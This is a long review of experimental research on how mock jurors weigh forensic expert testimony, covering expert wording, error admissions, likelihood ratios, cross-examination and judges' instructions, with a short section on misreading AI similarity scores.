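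Participants did notice some changes in wording, which is evidence against the objection that these results were flat because a changed phrase in a page of text is easy to miss. In Garrett and Mitchell's first experiment, a short remark that the print could have come from someone else removed nearly all the weight participants gave to a match, and in the 2025 study "cannot exclude" cut convictions by almost a third. A ceiling on the scores doesn't explain the flat results either, since ratings for a match were near the middle of the scale and fewer than half the participants convicted. Wording mattered when it suggested that the defendant might not be the source, but not when it changed only how sure the examiner sounded.

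The reply is stronger against a study by Cassidy Koolmees and colleagues at Florida International University, who presented it at a forensic science conference. In 2018 the US Justice Department issued rules on what its forensic examiners may say in court, including a ban on calling a method infallible. Koolmees's team had participants listen to a full mock trial in which the expert broke between zero and five of these rules. Samantha Springer, who summarised the talk for CSAFE, reports that the six groups did not differ in their confidence in the verdict or in their ratings of the expert's credibility and the evidence's clarity, strength and usefulness. Participants responded differently from those who heard no breaches only when the expert broke four or five rules. Springer's account does not make clear whether the difference was in their ratings of quality, their verdicts or both.

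It is fair to call these people insensitive to the rules, but that is hardly surprising. Nobody had told them the rules existed, and a breach may sound like any other confident remark by a witness. Springer also gives no sample size, and a small study could easily miss a modest effect. The result is still worrying because real jurors don't know the rules either, so a court can't count on them to notice when an examiner breaks one. LaBat and colleagues, several of whom worked with Koolmees, had more success after showing people a short instructional video.

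### When the examiner admits a mistake is possible

Garrett and Mitchell looked more closely at error in a second experiment with 689 people in the United States. They moved the print to the robber's gun because some people in the first experiment had pointed out that the defendant might have been a customer. In half the versions, the examiner conceded that human error is always possible, then claimed never to have made a mistake. In the other half, the examiner acknowledged that studies had found mistakes by fingerprint examiners and that the defendant might not be the source of this print.

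The fingerprint examiner's admission lowered the average guilt rating from 5.41 to 4.91 and the estimated probability that the defendant had left the print from 76% to 68%. Without any fingerprint evidence the guilt rating was 3.30, so the admission removed about a quarter of what the fingerprint had added. Whether the examiner volunteered it or the defence lawyer drew it out made no reliable difference. Earlier experiments had mixed results. Koehler found in 2011 that a shoe-print expert was less persuasive after volunteering a risk of error, but that the same risk had no effect when it came out in cross-examination. In McQuiston-Surrett and Saks's 2009 experiment on hair comparison, neither cross-examination nor a judge's instruction about the method's limits changed how likely people thought it was that the hair came from the defendant.

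In some versions, Garrett and Mitchell also had the examiner describe the standard procedure, in which examiners analyse the print, compare it, evaluate the similarity, and have a colleague verify the conclusion. This may have reduced the effect of the examiner's admission of error, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, it deserves more attention, because jurors can't learn from a description of careful-sounding steps how often those steps lead to the wrong person.

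In the Arizona State project, groups of jury-eligible residents of the Phoenix area watched one of two filmed trials, a rape case built around a bite mark or an attempted murder case built around a fingerprint (Schweitzer, *Jurors' Judgments About Forensic Identification Evidence, Arizona, 2011-2014*). They answered a questionnaire after the film, deliberated, and then answered another. In some versions of one experiment, the forensic witness conceded that the analysis might contain errors. Martin and Moore (2018), in *Study of Juror Judgments*, report that this concession lowered the value of the bite mark evidence but raised the perceived credibility of the fingerprint analysis.

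Schweitzer's explanation is that jurors probably had more faith in fingerprints to begin with. The experiment didn't test how this would affect their reactions, but an expert who says "I could be wrong" may show jurors both that the method can fail and that the witness is frank. This would confirm the doubts of jurors who already distrust bite marks, while jurors who are sure of fingerprints wouldn't be much troubled by the possibility of a rare mistake and would mainly remember the witness's honesty.

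Garrett and Mitchell also start from people's high opinion of fingerprints, but they predict the opposite effect. They argue that admitting error hurts fingerprint evidence because it contradicts people's belief that the method is nearly infallible. Garrett, Crozier and Grady's comparison of fingerprints and voices supports their account. CSAFE (2020) reports that error rates in that study lowered people's trust, most of all where they had assumed the method was reliable. People's high opinion of fingerprints doesn't yet explain either a rise or a fall, because it could explain both equally well.

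Differences between the experiments may explain their different results. Garrett and Mitchell's participants read about a robbery in which the fingerprint was almost the only evidence, and they heard that this particular identification might be wrong. Schweitzer's participants watched a 35-to-40-minute trial that included other evidence. The two groups also answered different questions. A juror could think more highly of a frank witness and still be a little less sure that the defendant did it, so both results could be correct.

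The Arizona result is also sensible in one respect. The jurors rated bite mark evidence lower than fingerprint evidence, and bite mark examiners do have a far worse record of false matches. Relying on prior beliefs isn't foolish if they track accuracy even roughly. It becomes dangerous when a method is familiar but nobody has tested it properly, as with hair comparison when the Watkins jury heard about it.

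Schweitzer (2015), in *Communicating Forensic Science*, is more pessimistic about the project as a whole. Jurors relied heavily on the expert's experience and claimed certainty, and they seemed insensitive to evidence that a technique produces errors. Martin and Moore's summary is more favorable to jurors on this last point, since they at least responded to a concession about error, which shifted their judgments of bite-mark evidence one way and of fingerprint evidence the other.

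### Credentials, charm and a good explanation

Psychologists often explain jurors' reliance on an expert's experience with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. When people have the knowledge and energy to follow an argument, they judge it mainly on its merits. When they don't, they rely on signals that are easier to judge, including source cues such as the speaker's title, manner or confidence. Jurors seem likely to judge expert testimony in this second way, because it is technical and they didn't choose the subject.

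The theory predicts that credentials should matter more as testimony gets harder to understand. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested this with a filmed civil trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had made a worker ill. They varied how complex an expert's testimony was and how impressive the expert's credentials were. The better-credentialed expert was more persuasive only when the testimony was complex. When it was simpler, mock jurors relied mainly on what the expert said.

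This suggests that jurors fall back on credentials, as most people do when choosing a surgeon. That isn't irrational in itself, but it helps in court only if credentials go along with accuracy, and Schweitzer notes that there is no evidence that more experienced forensic scientists are more accurate. Yet Koehler, Saks and colleagues (2016), in *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, found that the examiner's background and experience had a strong and consistent effect on how strong people thought the evidence was, while the sophistication of the technology had no effect. Whether the method had been scientifically tested made some difference in an online experiment but none in a realistic jury simulation.

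The difference between the online and filmed results may reflect a weak manipulation. Online participants read only a few paragraphs, so a sentence about testing stands out. In a film of half an hour or more, the same sentence is heard once among much other talk, so jurors in the simulation may have missed it rather than thought it unimportant. The result for a defendant is the same, but the remedy is different. A lawyer can repeat a point that jurors missed, but if they don't see why testing matters, someone has to explain it.

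Likeability is a better test than experience of whether jurors respond to traits of the expert rather than the quality of the testimony, because few people would expect a friendly psychologist to predict violence better than a rude one. Experiments had found that likeable experts seem more credible, but Younan and Martire (2021), in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, pointed out that the likeable experts had also been more modest about their conclusions. Modesty about uncertain conclusions is good science, so people may have been responding to better testimony.

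Younan and Martire therefore varied the quality of the expert's evidence and the expert's manner separately. Across two studies, 456 participants chose between a death sentence and life in prison for a convicted murderer, after expert testimony on whether he would be violent again. In the high-quality version, a specialist had interviewed him for 15 hours, used a validated risk assessment and had a tested accuracy of at least 90%. In the low-quality version, a psychotherapist with two years in practice had seen him for 30 minutes, altered the assessment, and had the opinion checked by a law enforcement official working on the same case. In each version, the expert was either warm and respectful or arrogant, complaining that the questions were repetitive.

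Good evidence was more persuasive than bad, and unpleasant experts were less persuasive than neutral or pleasant ones, however good their evidence was. But likeability didn't carry over to the sentence. The sentence was predicted by whether people thought the discipline was valid, the expert trustworthy, and the opinion clear and suitably cautious. These are closer to the right reasons than we would expect from credulous jurors. However, the good and bad experts differed on eight attributes at once, as in two of the studies that Martire and colleagues pooled.

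*The Message or the Messenger*, which reports three experiments with 1,853 mock jurors in all, found that credentials had even less influence. The expert testified about touch DNA, which comes from the few cells a person leaves by handling something. The researchers varied the expert's gender, degree (bachelor's or doctorate), and role (processing the sample or only supervising). None of these consistently influenced verdicts. The only consistent predictor of how expert the witness seemed, and through that of the verdict, was how satisfying the mock jurors found the explanation.

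This is hard to reconcile with the strong effect of background in the 2016 paper. One reason may be that researchers often change several cues at once. An examiner with an "impressive background" may have more years of experience, more cases and a better job title, while a degree alone may have little effect. The measures also differ, since the 2016 effect was on ratings of the evidence, whereas experience didn't seem to change the verdicts in the Arizona trials.

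Satisfaction is a better guide than a diploma in one respect, because it is at least a response to what the expert said. But people can be satisfied by an explanation even when they can't tell whether it is correct, and an examiner can explain a worthless method clearly. The cause could also run the other way. People who had already decided that the defendant was guilty may have been more easily satisfied by the expert who agreed with them. In the first two experiments the researchers only measured satisfaction, so they couldn't rule this out. In the third they also tried to change it by varying how confident, clear and fluent the testimony was.

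### Too much trust compared with what?

Most of these experiments test whether jurors respond to the right things, not whether they trust examiners too much, which depends on how often the examiners are right.

Mock jurors in Garrett and Mitchell's study seem to have treated fingerprint evidence cautiously. Those who read that the defendant's print matched put the probability that he left it at about 64% on average. In Lund and Iyer's example, a listener who knows nothing about an examiner's test record multiplies the odds by 4 on hearing of a match, so she would have to start at about 31% to reach 64%. A listener who knows the test record multiplies the odds by 358 and would have to start at only 1 in 200, which seems far too low for a man whom police had arrested near the shop soon after the robbery. The average mock juror was therefore about as cautious as a careful listener who doesn't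 know the test record, and much more cautious than the best data on examiners would justify.

Testimony in the defendant's favour moved people even less. When the examiner testified that the print came from someone else, participants still gave a 42% chance that the defendant had left it, and they rated him about as likely to be the robber as did people who had read nothing about fingerprints. Garrett and Mitchell suspect that some assumed the prosecution must have other evidence. Some may also have read carelessly because they were paid only 25 or 50 cents. People who simply believed the expert would have given an answer close to zero. Any bias here is towards the prosecution, not towards experts in general. An average near the middle could also hide many people who took a match as certain.

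Researchers disagree about how much weight a firearms match deserves. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) tested 228 trained examiners under conditions meant to resemble ordinary casework. They found low error rates, although the examiners called more than a fifth of the comparisons inconclusive. If examiners perform that way in real cases, jurors are right to give a match a lot of weight. But in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), a group of statisticians argues that every such study they could find has flaws serious enough to make it invalid. If they are right, nobody knows how much weight a match deserves, and the mock jurors who convicted three times as often after hearing about one were guessing, as even a perfectly rational juror would have had to.

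## The view that jurors give statistical evidence too little weight

When an examiner says only that two bullets match, jurors have to guess how strong that evidence is. Many statisticians and forensic scientists would therefore like experts to state the strength of their evidence as a number, preferably a likelihood ratio. Researchers who have tried this on mock jurors mostly report that people change their beliefs much less than the number warrants, and often treat an enormous number much like a modest one. If real jurors do the same, they may give careful experts too little weight, in addition to trusting confident ones too much.

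### What a ratio of 109 should do

A likelihood ratio only multiplies the odds a juror already holds, so it can't show on its own how likely it is that the defendant's gun fired the bullet. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) therefore has the expert supply the ratio and the decision-maker supply the starting odds.

Lund and Iyer calculated a ratio for fingerprint examiners from test results, and Ypma (2024) did the same for several forensic methods in *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements*. In a large test, examiners declared an identification for 1,076 of 1,429 bullets that came from the gun in question (75%) and, wrongly, for 20 of 2,891 that came from another gun (0.7%), a ratio of about 109.

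If a juror thinks, before the examiner speaks, that there is a 1% chance that the defendant's gun fired the bullet, the odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 109 gives odds of 109 to 99, or a probability of about 52%. A juror who starts at 50% ends at 109 to 1, or about 99%.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| 109 | 52% | 92% | 99% |
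| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |

By the same method, Ypma estimates the likelihood ratio of an identification at 376 for fingerprints, 113 for footwear, 81 for cartridge cases and 17 for handwriting. These figures are rough, and the true ratios may be higher, because some of the tests used deliberately difficult pairs from different sources and a second examiner often checks the result in casework. The statisticians who reject every existing firearms study would presumably reject the figure of 109 too.

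An average also hides large differences between pairs of bullets. In *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024) estimated a ratio for each pair in a test, based on how much the examiners agreed about it. For one pair, 30 of 52 examiners declared an identification, and the ratio was about 5. For another, 36 of 38 did, and the ratio was about 5,100, although an examiner could have reported either pair in court as an identification.

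According to research that Ypma cites, both experts and the public expect a fingerprint identification to have a likelihood ratio above 100,000. Ypma concludes that people overrate the word "identification", underrate numerical ratios, or both.

### Ten or a hundred thousand

Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018), in *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, tested whether jurors take account of the size of a fingerprint statistic. They gave a nationally representative sample of people eligible for jury service a robbery case in which an examiner either declared a match in the usual way or reported how many times more likely the similarity between the prints was if they came from the same source than if they came from different sources. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) reports that people's answers about whether the defendant had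 left the prints did not differ significantly when this ratio ranged from 10 to 100,000. Garrett and colleagues describe the result slightly more favourably in their own summary, reporting that people gave lower estimates for the weaker statistical evidence but otherwise didn't distinguish between the numbers.

How serious a mistake it is to treat these ratios alike depends on what jurors believed before they heard about the fingerprint. For a juror who starts at 1%, raising the ratio from 10 to 100,000 changes the conclusion from "probably not" to near certainty, so the mistake is serious. For a juror who starts at one in three, a ratio of 10 already gives 83%, and 100,000 can add only 17 points.

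Other researchers measure that starting belief by asking people for the odds of guilt before the expert testifies. They ask again afterward and divide the later odds by the earlier ones to get the ratio that the person in effect used. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers that presented numerical ratios. When the expert gave a ratio of 1 million, the typical person often behaved as if it were less than 10.

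Most of these studies found that people gave more weight to a higher ratio, but nearly all of them compared only two values. In an experiment that compared five, people gave about the same estimates for ratios of 5 and 55. Their estimates were higher for 550, 5,500 and 550,000, but about the same for all three. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people sort ratios into small and large, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

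### What the expert's number leaves out

Jurors may have good reasons to discount a statistic. When a DNA analyst says that one person in a million would match, the figure covers only the chance that someone matches by coincidence. It does not include the chance that the laboratory mixed up the samples or that somebody planted the evidence.

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, designed an experiment to allow for this. Their 541 online participants read about a woman who was sexually assaulted at home and couldn't identify her attacker. The suspect, Brian Kelly, had been near the scene but didn't fit her first description and had a plausible alibi. At first, participants learned that the forensic test was inconclusive, and only 3.6% voted to convict. They were then asked to suppose that the test had linked Kelly to the crime, through DNA on a bathroom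 tap or a shoe print on a waxed floor. The expert called the evidence moderate or very strong in one of three formats:

- a random match probability, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person or shoe would match (1 in 100 or 1 in a million)
- a likelihood ratio (100 or 1 million)
- words ("moderate support" or "very strong support")

Participants also estimated the chances that coincidence, a laboratory error or a frame-up would incriminate an innocent man. Thompson and Newman used these estimates to calculate how much the evidence should have changed each person's view. The proper ratio is roughly 1 divided by the sum of the three chances. Suppose a juror puts laboratory error at 1 in 1,000 and a frame-up at 1 in 10,000. If the expert puts the chance of coincidence at 1 in a million, the ratio is about 900. If the expert puts it at 1 in 100, the ratio is about 90. A juror who allows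 for error and frame-ups should therefore treat the expert's two numbers as differing by a factor of about ten, even though they differ by a factor of 10,000.

Participants who answered on a printed scale, with each step about ten times more likely than the one below, came close to that pattern. They treated the very strong evidence as multiplying the odds by about 100 and the moderate evidence as multiplying them by about 10. For DNA, they changed their answers by close to the amount their own estimates of error implied. For shoe prints, they moved about one and a half steps too little, which means they gave the evidence roughly a thirtieth of the weight it should have had.

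Some of the doubt about shoe prints is reasonable. Ypma's figure for a footwear identification is 113, so a juror has reason to disbelieve an expert who claims a million. But Thompson and Newman asked people in their study how likely a false match was, and participants gave the shoe print too little weight even allowing for their answers. Thompson and Newman suggest that people also judge how credible a type of evidence is in general, and that DNA benefits from its reputation. Participants also erred in the other direction, thinking a laboratory mistake was less likely when the matching profile was rarer, although the expert had told them that the number didn't cover such mistakes.

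How researchers ask the question makes a large difference. About half the participants had to write in the odds, and they typically behaved as if the evidence were worth 1.5, when their own estimates of error implied about 98. Thompson and Newman suspect that written odds make people look less rational than they are, because people find it hard to come up with large numbers. They also concede that the printed scale might exaggerate. Morrison and colleagues, who include Thompson, now recommend asking for written odds, because they think people may just pick a position on a printed scale without attending to the numbers.

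Someone who answers in whole percentages from 1% to 99% can't show an effective ratio above 9,801, however persuasive the evidence. Morrison and colleagues also point out that seven of the papers asked about guilt when the expert had spoken only about the source of a trace. A juror could fully accept that the defendant's shoe made the print and still think he had been there for an innocent reason. So the questions account for part of the reported gap between a million and ten, but nobody knows how much.

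### The same number in different words

Verdicts in the Kelly case responded most reliably to the strength of the evidence when the expert gave a random match probability. For shoe prints, a likelihood ratio of 1 million persuaded people no more than a ratio of 100, and the verbal descriptions did no better. Format may matter less when people read an entire expert report instead of an extract. *Current state*, a 2026 review of research on DNA evidence, describes a study of this kind by Bali and Martire, in which the format of the conclusion made no significant difference.

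An expert can express the same match probability as a 0.1% chance that a random person would match, or as about 2,000 matching people in a city of two million. Koehler (2001) studied how people respond to probabilities and frequencies like these. Thompson and Newman summarise this line of work as showing that people give a DNA match less weight when the wording makes it easier to imagine someone else who would match.

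Jurors are right to consider those 2,000 people if there is no other evidence, because the defendant is then only one of them. But a juror who concludes that the match is nearly worthless is mistaken, because it rules out 99.9% of the city. Lawyers call this mistake the defense attorney's fallacy, and 49% of the participants in the Kelly case accepted a statement of it as a correct reading of the expert's testimony.

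Jurors can also make the opposite mistake and give statistics too much weight. A juror who commits the prosecutor's fallacy takes the expert's ratio as the final odds and ignores the starting odds. In the bullet example, someone who started at 1% would conclude that the odds are 109 to 1, or 99%. The right answer is 52%. Nearly two thirds of Thompson and Newman's participants accepted at least one statement containing this kind of error, although they rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7 on average. Of those who accepted only the prosecution's version, 32% convicted, compared with 3% of those who accepted only the defense version. People may partly have chosen the reading that suited their verdict, but the same statistic clearly doesn't affect all jurors in the same way.

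These agreement rates probably overstate how often jurors reason like this unprompted. As Morrison and colleagues note, the false statements sounded much like the testimony, so a hurried reader might tick "correct". Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, looked at the odds people gave after watching an expert testify on video. Excluding people who started at even odds, for whom the fallacy and the right answer coincide, 17% gave odds that fitted the fallacy. This fell to 13% when the expert explained what a likelihood ratio means, which was not convincing evidence that the explanation helped. The share who used the ratio exactly as the arithmetic requires was 3% with the explanation and under 1% without it.

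### When weak support for guilt sounds like innocence

British forensic guidance recommends the phrase "weak or limited" support for likelihood ratios between 1 and 10. A ratio of 4.5 should raise a juror's belief in the defendant's guilt from 50% to about 82%. But in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) found that the typical mock juror became *less* inclined to think the defendant guilty when an expert said that the evidence offered weak or limited support for the prosecution's account. Researchers call this the weak evidence effect.

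In a follow-up with 404 people and a burglary case, 64% of those who read the verbal phrase moved in the wrong direction. The share was 32% among those who also saw the whole scale of phrases with the matching numbers, and 13% among those who got only a number. Some of that 13% may not have been paying attention.

The weak evidence effect is mostly a real error. Jurors might count weak evidence against the prosecution because they think the police would normally have found something better against a guilty man. But that reasoning should apply equally to a low number, which rarely had this effect. More likely, people heard "weak support for guilt" as "guilt is unlikely", confusing the strength of the evidence with the probability of the conclusion, as in the prosecutor's fallacy. Experts can largely avoid the error by giving the number.

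### Believing a statistic and refusing to act on it

People can also accept a statistic and still not base a verdict on it. The psychologist Gary Wells showed this in 1992 with a civil case about a bus that killed a woman's dog. She couldn't tell which company's bus it was. Some mock jurors learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the bus traffic on that road. Others learned that an attendant had recorded a blue bus there at the time, and that 20% of the attendant's records were wrong. Both groups put the chance that a blue bus was responsible at about 80%. But only 8.2% of those who heard the traffic figure found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of those who heard about the attendant.

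In a civil case the plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely than not, so an 80% probability looks like enough. Wells proposed that people want evidence whose truth depends on what happened. The attendant's record is right or wrong depending on which bus hit the dog, whereas the traffic share is the same either way. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé argued in 1999 that people hesitate to find the company liable when they can easily picture the other company's bus hitting the dog. Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes found in 2012 that people who decided for the company tended to think it unfair to blame anyone based only on what is likely.

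The fairness objection has some force. A court that relied on the traffic figure would hold the Blue Bus Company liable for every unwitnessed accident on that road, including the fifth that its rival caused, whereas the attendant's mistakes would fall on both companies. But a court that always refused to rely on the figure would be wrong four times in five. Deciding which is worse is a question about justice as much as arithmetic, so the Wells effect is poor evidence that jurors can't handle numbers. Because of the effect, though, researchers who record only verdicts may mistake a refusal to act on a statistic for a failure to believe it.

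### What a score from an AI tool leaves out

Many AI tools report a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.92 for the similarity of two faces. The score doesn't reflect the defendant's alibi or how many other people could have been in the street, so 0.92 doesn't mean there is a 92% chance that he is the man on the camera, much less that he is guilty. It would be natural to read the score that way, though.

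The 0.92 score isn't a likelihood ratio either. Calculating one requires running the tool on many pairs of photographs already known to show the same person or different people, and counting how often each kind of pair scores about 0.92. In a hypothetical example, if 30% of same-person pairs and 0.3% of different-person pairs get that score, the ratio is 100. With a worse tool, the figures might be 30% and 10%, which gives a ratio of 3, but the jury would still see 0.92. The two scales also differ in that a probability of 1.0 means certainty, while a likelihood ratio of 1.0 means the evidence has no value.

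Some laboratory software for interpreting mixtures of several people's DNA reports a likelihood ratio. The Federal Judicial Center's *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*, a guide for US judges, lists the software's weaknesses. The program always returns a result, however poor the sample. An analyst has to enter the number of contributors, which can be very hard to determine, and two programs may give contradictory results for the same sample. Fenton, Jamieson and colleagues (2020) add in *On the limitations of probabilistic claims* that the ratio usually compares the defendant with an unrelated stranger, so it can be very high even when the defendant's brother would fit the sample better.

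Converting a similarity score into a likelihood ratio also loses information, because two very different pairs of items can get the same score. *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence* (2020) concludes that the resulting errors may often make no difference to a juror, assuming jurors notice only the broad band a ratio falls into. If jurors distinguish only small ratios from large ones, they would miss bigger errors too. A juror who starts at a probability of 1% should end at 99% with a ratio of 10,000 and at 83% with a ratio of 500, but might treat the two ratios alike.

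The starting odds matter most when the tool itself found the suspect. Aggadi and colleagues imagine a database search of 100,000 guns, each equally likely to have fired the bullet. Even a likelihood ratio of 10,000 for one gun leaves the odds that it fired the bullet at about 1 to 10. The same arithmetic applies to a man whose face came up in a search of 100,000 photographs, if there is no other evidence against him.

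## The view that jurors judge well when the trial helps them

Some researchers think ordinary jurors can judge technical evidence well if someone challenges it, someone explains it and the jurors can talk it over. They think people do badly in mock jury studies partly because the studies leave these things out. A mock juror usually reads a few pages and answers the questions alone, so nobody corrects her if she misreads an expert's statistic. At a real trial, a lawyer for the other side would challenge the statistic, a second expert might dispute it, and eleven other jurors would argue about it afterwards.

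The US Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in *Daubert*. The justices expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and the judge's instructions to limit the damage if a judge let bad science through. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera spent much of the next thirty years testing that expectation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, she concludes that cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors only sometimes.

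It matters whether each aid helps jurors tell strong evidence from weak or only makes them more sceptical of evidence in general. Many experiments on these aids can't show which it does, because they include only flawed evidence.

### Cross-examination and the discussion that follows

The clearest evidence for this view comes from an experiment by Salerno and colleagues, in which 192 students acting as mock jurors listened to a civil trial with two opposing experts. In the trial, a worker blamed his colon cancer on PCBs. One expert described a sound study of rats that had an untreated control group, used realistic doses and was published after peer review. The other expert's study had none of these features. The sound study favoured the worker for half the students and the company for the other half, so sympathy for one side couldn't explain the results.

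Lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half the students also heard a lawyer expose the three flaws in the weak study. Everyone rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, deliberated in a group of six for up to half an hour, and then rated the experts again.

| Average credibility rating (1–6) | Sound expert | Flawed expert | Gap |
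|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer exposed the flaws, before discussion | 4.52 | 4.45 | 0.07 |
| Lawyer exposed the flaws, after discussion | 5.07 | 3.52 | 1.55 |
| Lawyer attacked only credentials and fees, before discussion | 4.64 | 4.88 | −0.24 |
| Lawyer attacked only credentials and fees, after discussion | 4.76 | 4.36 | 0.40 |

Even students who had heard the flaws exposed in cross-examination rated the two experts almost equally at first. Only after discussion did the sound expert gain credibility and the flawed one lose it. This shows sensitivity to the quality of the evidence, because general scepticism would have lowered both ratings. Cross-examination seems to have helped largely by giving the group something useful to discuss. However, discussion also gave the students an extra half hour to think, and the study had no comparison group that spent that time thinking alone, so some of the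 improvement may not have come from discussion.

The results for verdicts are less clear. Salerno and colleagues combined each student's verdict and confidence into a 22-point scale. In their statistical model, discussion made students more accurate if they had heard the flaws exposed. Among students who had heard only the attacks on credentials and fees, those who don't enjoy effortful thinking became slightly less accurate, though this result just missed statistical significance. But the plain averages rose by about 1.2 points in both conditions, so the credibility ratings are better evidence that exposing the flaws improved the discussion.

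Only 13 of the 32 groups agreed within half an hour on the verdict that fitted the sound study. About a fifth ran out of time, and the rest sided with the flawed expert. Yet most of the discussion was about the research, which accounted for 80% of the groups' 1,642 comments about the experts. Another 14% concerned source cues such as credentials.

One well-informed juror may be enough to help a jury. Scobie (2018), in *Considering Forensic Science*, describes a 2007 experiment by Kaasa and colleagues on how much a bullet match proves. Mock jurors who deliberated could tell stronger statistical evidence from weaker, thanks to a minority who were confident with statistics. A jury of twelve is more likely than a group of six to include such a person, but that person can help only if the others listen.

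How well cross-examination works also depends on what is wrong with the evidence. Kovera reports in her Association for Psychological Science review that well-informed questioning helped mock jurors see the problem with a missing control group, but not with a study that failed to measure what it claimed to measure or with an unreliable psychological test. Perhaps a missing control group is easier to explain. A lawyer can ask what happened to the rats that got no PCBs, whereas a juror who hears that a test is unreliable has to work out how far off its scores might be.

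*Daubert* also assumed that lawyers would know which questions to ask. When Kovera and two colleagues showed lawyers an expert's planned testimony, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude it, whether the research behind it was good or bad. They also planned to question the study's design as often when it was good as when it was flawed. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* adds that jurors must also understand why a lawyer's question matters and be able to apply the answer to the case. In Scobie's third experiment, mock jurors didn't rate fingerprint, voice or face comparison evidence as less reliable after scientifically informed questions than after questions about the expert's qualifications.

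### An opposing expert

Lawyers can also call their own expert to explain the flaws. Levett and Kovera tested this in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, using a written trial in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. Some mock jurors read only that expert's testimony. Others also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in some versions criticised the defence expert's methods.

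Mock jurors convicted more often whenever the prosecution called an opposing expert, whether the defence's research was good or bad and whether or not the opposing expert discussed methods. If that expert had helped jurors judge the research, the flawed defence expert should have lost more influence than the sound one. Instead, jurors became sceptical of all the expert testimony, so a side facing a sound expert could gain as much from hiring a critic as a side facing a poor one.

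Kovera reports one exception, in which an opposing expert made mock jurors more sensitive to the quality of the research. In Jones and Kovera (2015), the expert used a visual aid to take jurors through the flaws and explain why each one undermined the conclusion. The aid may help because jurors can follow the reasoning as they look at it, instead of hearing two experts disagree and deciding that nobody knows.

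Scobie argues that scepticism is sometimes the right goal. In two experiments, mock jurors read about an expert who had compared a face on camera footage with the defendant's. They rated the method less reliable when an opposing expert explained its weaknesses. Sensitivity is valuable when evidence of one kind varies in quality, as eyewitness evidence does. But if nobody has properly tested a method, all its results deserve less weight, so a general fall in trust is an improvement.

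This is a fair point about untested methods, but it holds only until some examiners have a test record. Jurors then need to tell those examiners apart from the rest. Scobie's experiments also don't show whether the same critic would have done as much damage to a well-tested method, though Levett and Kovera's results suggest that he might have.

### Instructions from the judge

Courts like instructions because they cost little and come from the judge, whom jurors trust to be neutral. The New Jersey instruction that Papailiou and colleagues tested, which lawyers call the *Henderson* instruction after the case that led to it, has the most research behind it. *Henderson Instructions* tested it on 468 adults who watched a simulated trial. The instruction changed how they saw the identification but not how they voted. It made them more sceptical of eyewitness identifications overall, but not better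 at recognising a poor one.

Jones, Bergold and colleagues found that no version of the instructions affected verdicts. Their mock jurors noticed without help whether the police had carried out the identification properly, which Papailiou's mostly did not. But they didn't notice how well the witness could have seen the crime, even when they received an instruction or heard an expert on eyewitness evidence. The expert's testimony reduced convictions whatever the quality of the identification, which is another scepticism effect.

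Other instructions have done little better. The shorter caution in Edith Greene's experiment made mock jurors reluctant to convict even on strong evidence. Papailiou and colleagues report that a simplified version, with clearer language and a better order, again made jurors sceptical but no better at telling strong evidence from weak. An Australian law reform body recommended a model instruction for judges to give on DNA evidence, but one controlled experiment found such an instruction ineffective.

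Scobie quotes the psychologists Cutler, Dexter and Penrod, who argued in 1990 that becoming sceptical takes little effort because a juror only has to believe the evidence a bit less. Becoming sensitive means going back over the evidence and judging it again. A judge who reads out a long list of ways memory can fail makes it easy for jurors to doubt the evidence but doesn't help them reassess it. Similarly, a court that warns jurors that AI can fake recordings might make them doubt genuine ones.

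If this explanation is right, an instruction should work better when it tells jurors exactly which fact to look for. Lockamyeir, Carlson and colleagues (2023) tested this with eyewitness confidence in *Keep It Simple*. Mock jurors tend to put too much weight on how sure a witness sounds in court, and too little on how sure the witness was when picking someone out. The researchers showed people photo line-ups with statements of confidence, supposedly made by the witness either straight away or much later in court.

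Part of the *Henderson* instruction was enough to lower people's estimates of guilt when a witness sounded highly confident in court. *Keep It Simple* reports that simple directions from an expert on eyewitness identification worked even better and helped people judge confidence according to when the witness expressed it. People were therefore sensitive to one feature of the evidence, but their task was much easier than following a trial, since they had a single fact to consider and didn't have to remember it through hours of testimony.

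### Teaching jurors the science

Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson (2010) tested the effect of teaching jurors in an Australian study, *Improving jury understanding and use of expert DNA evidence*. They first gave an online questionnaire to 3,611 people eligible for jury service to check what they already knew. Later, 470 of them watched a 35-minute simulated murder trial, adapted from a real case, in which the evidence against the defendant other than the DNA was weak.

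In six of the seven groups, a forensic expert gave an 18-minute tutorial on how laboratories produce a DNA profile and what a match means. The expert then reported a match that would occur by chance once in a billion people. The defence lawyer raised the possibility of contamination and human error. The judge told the seventh group that the DNA tests had been inconclusive.

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials*, a shorter account of the study, reports that the average test score rose from 24% before the trial to 59% after it. People who had seen the tutorial scored 63%, and those who hadn't scored 42%, so the tutorial probably accounts for about half of the rise. The improvement among people with no tutorial may have come from seeing the same questions twice, or from easier new questions on the second test.

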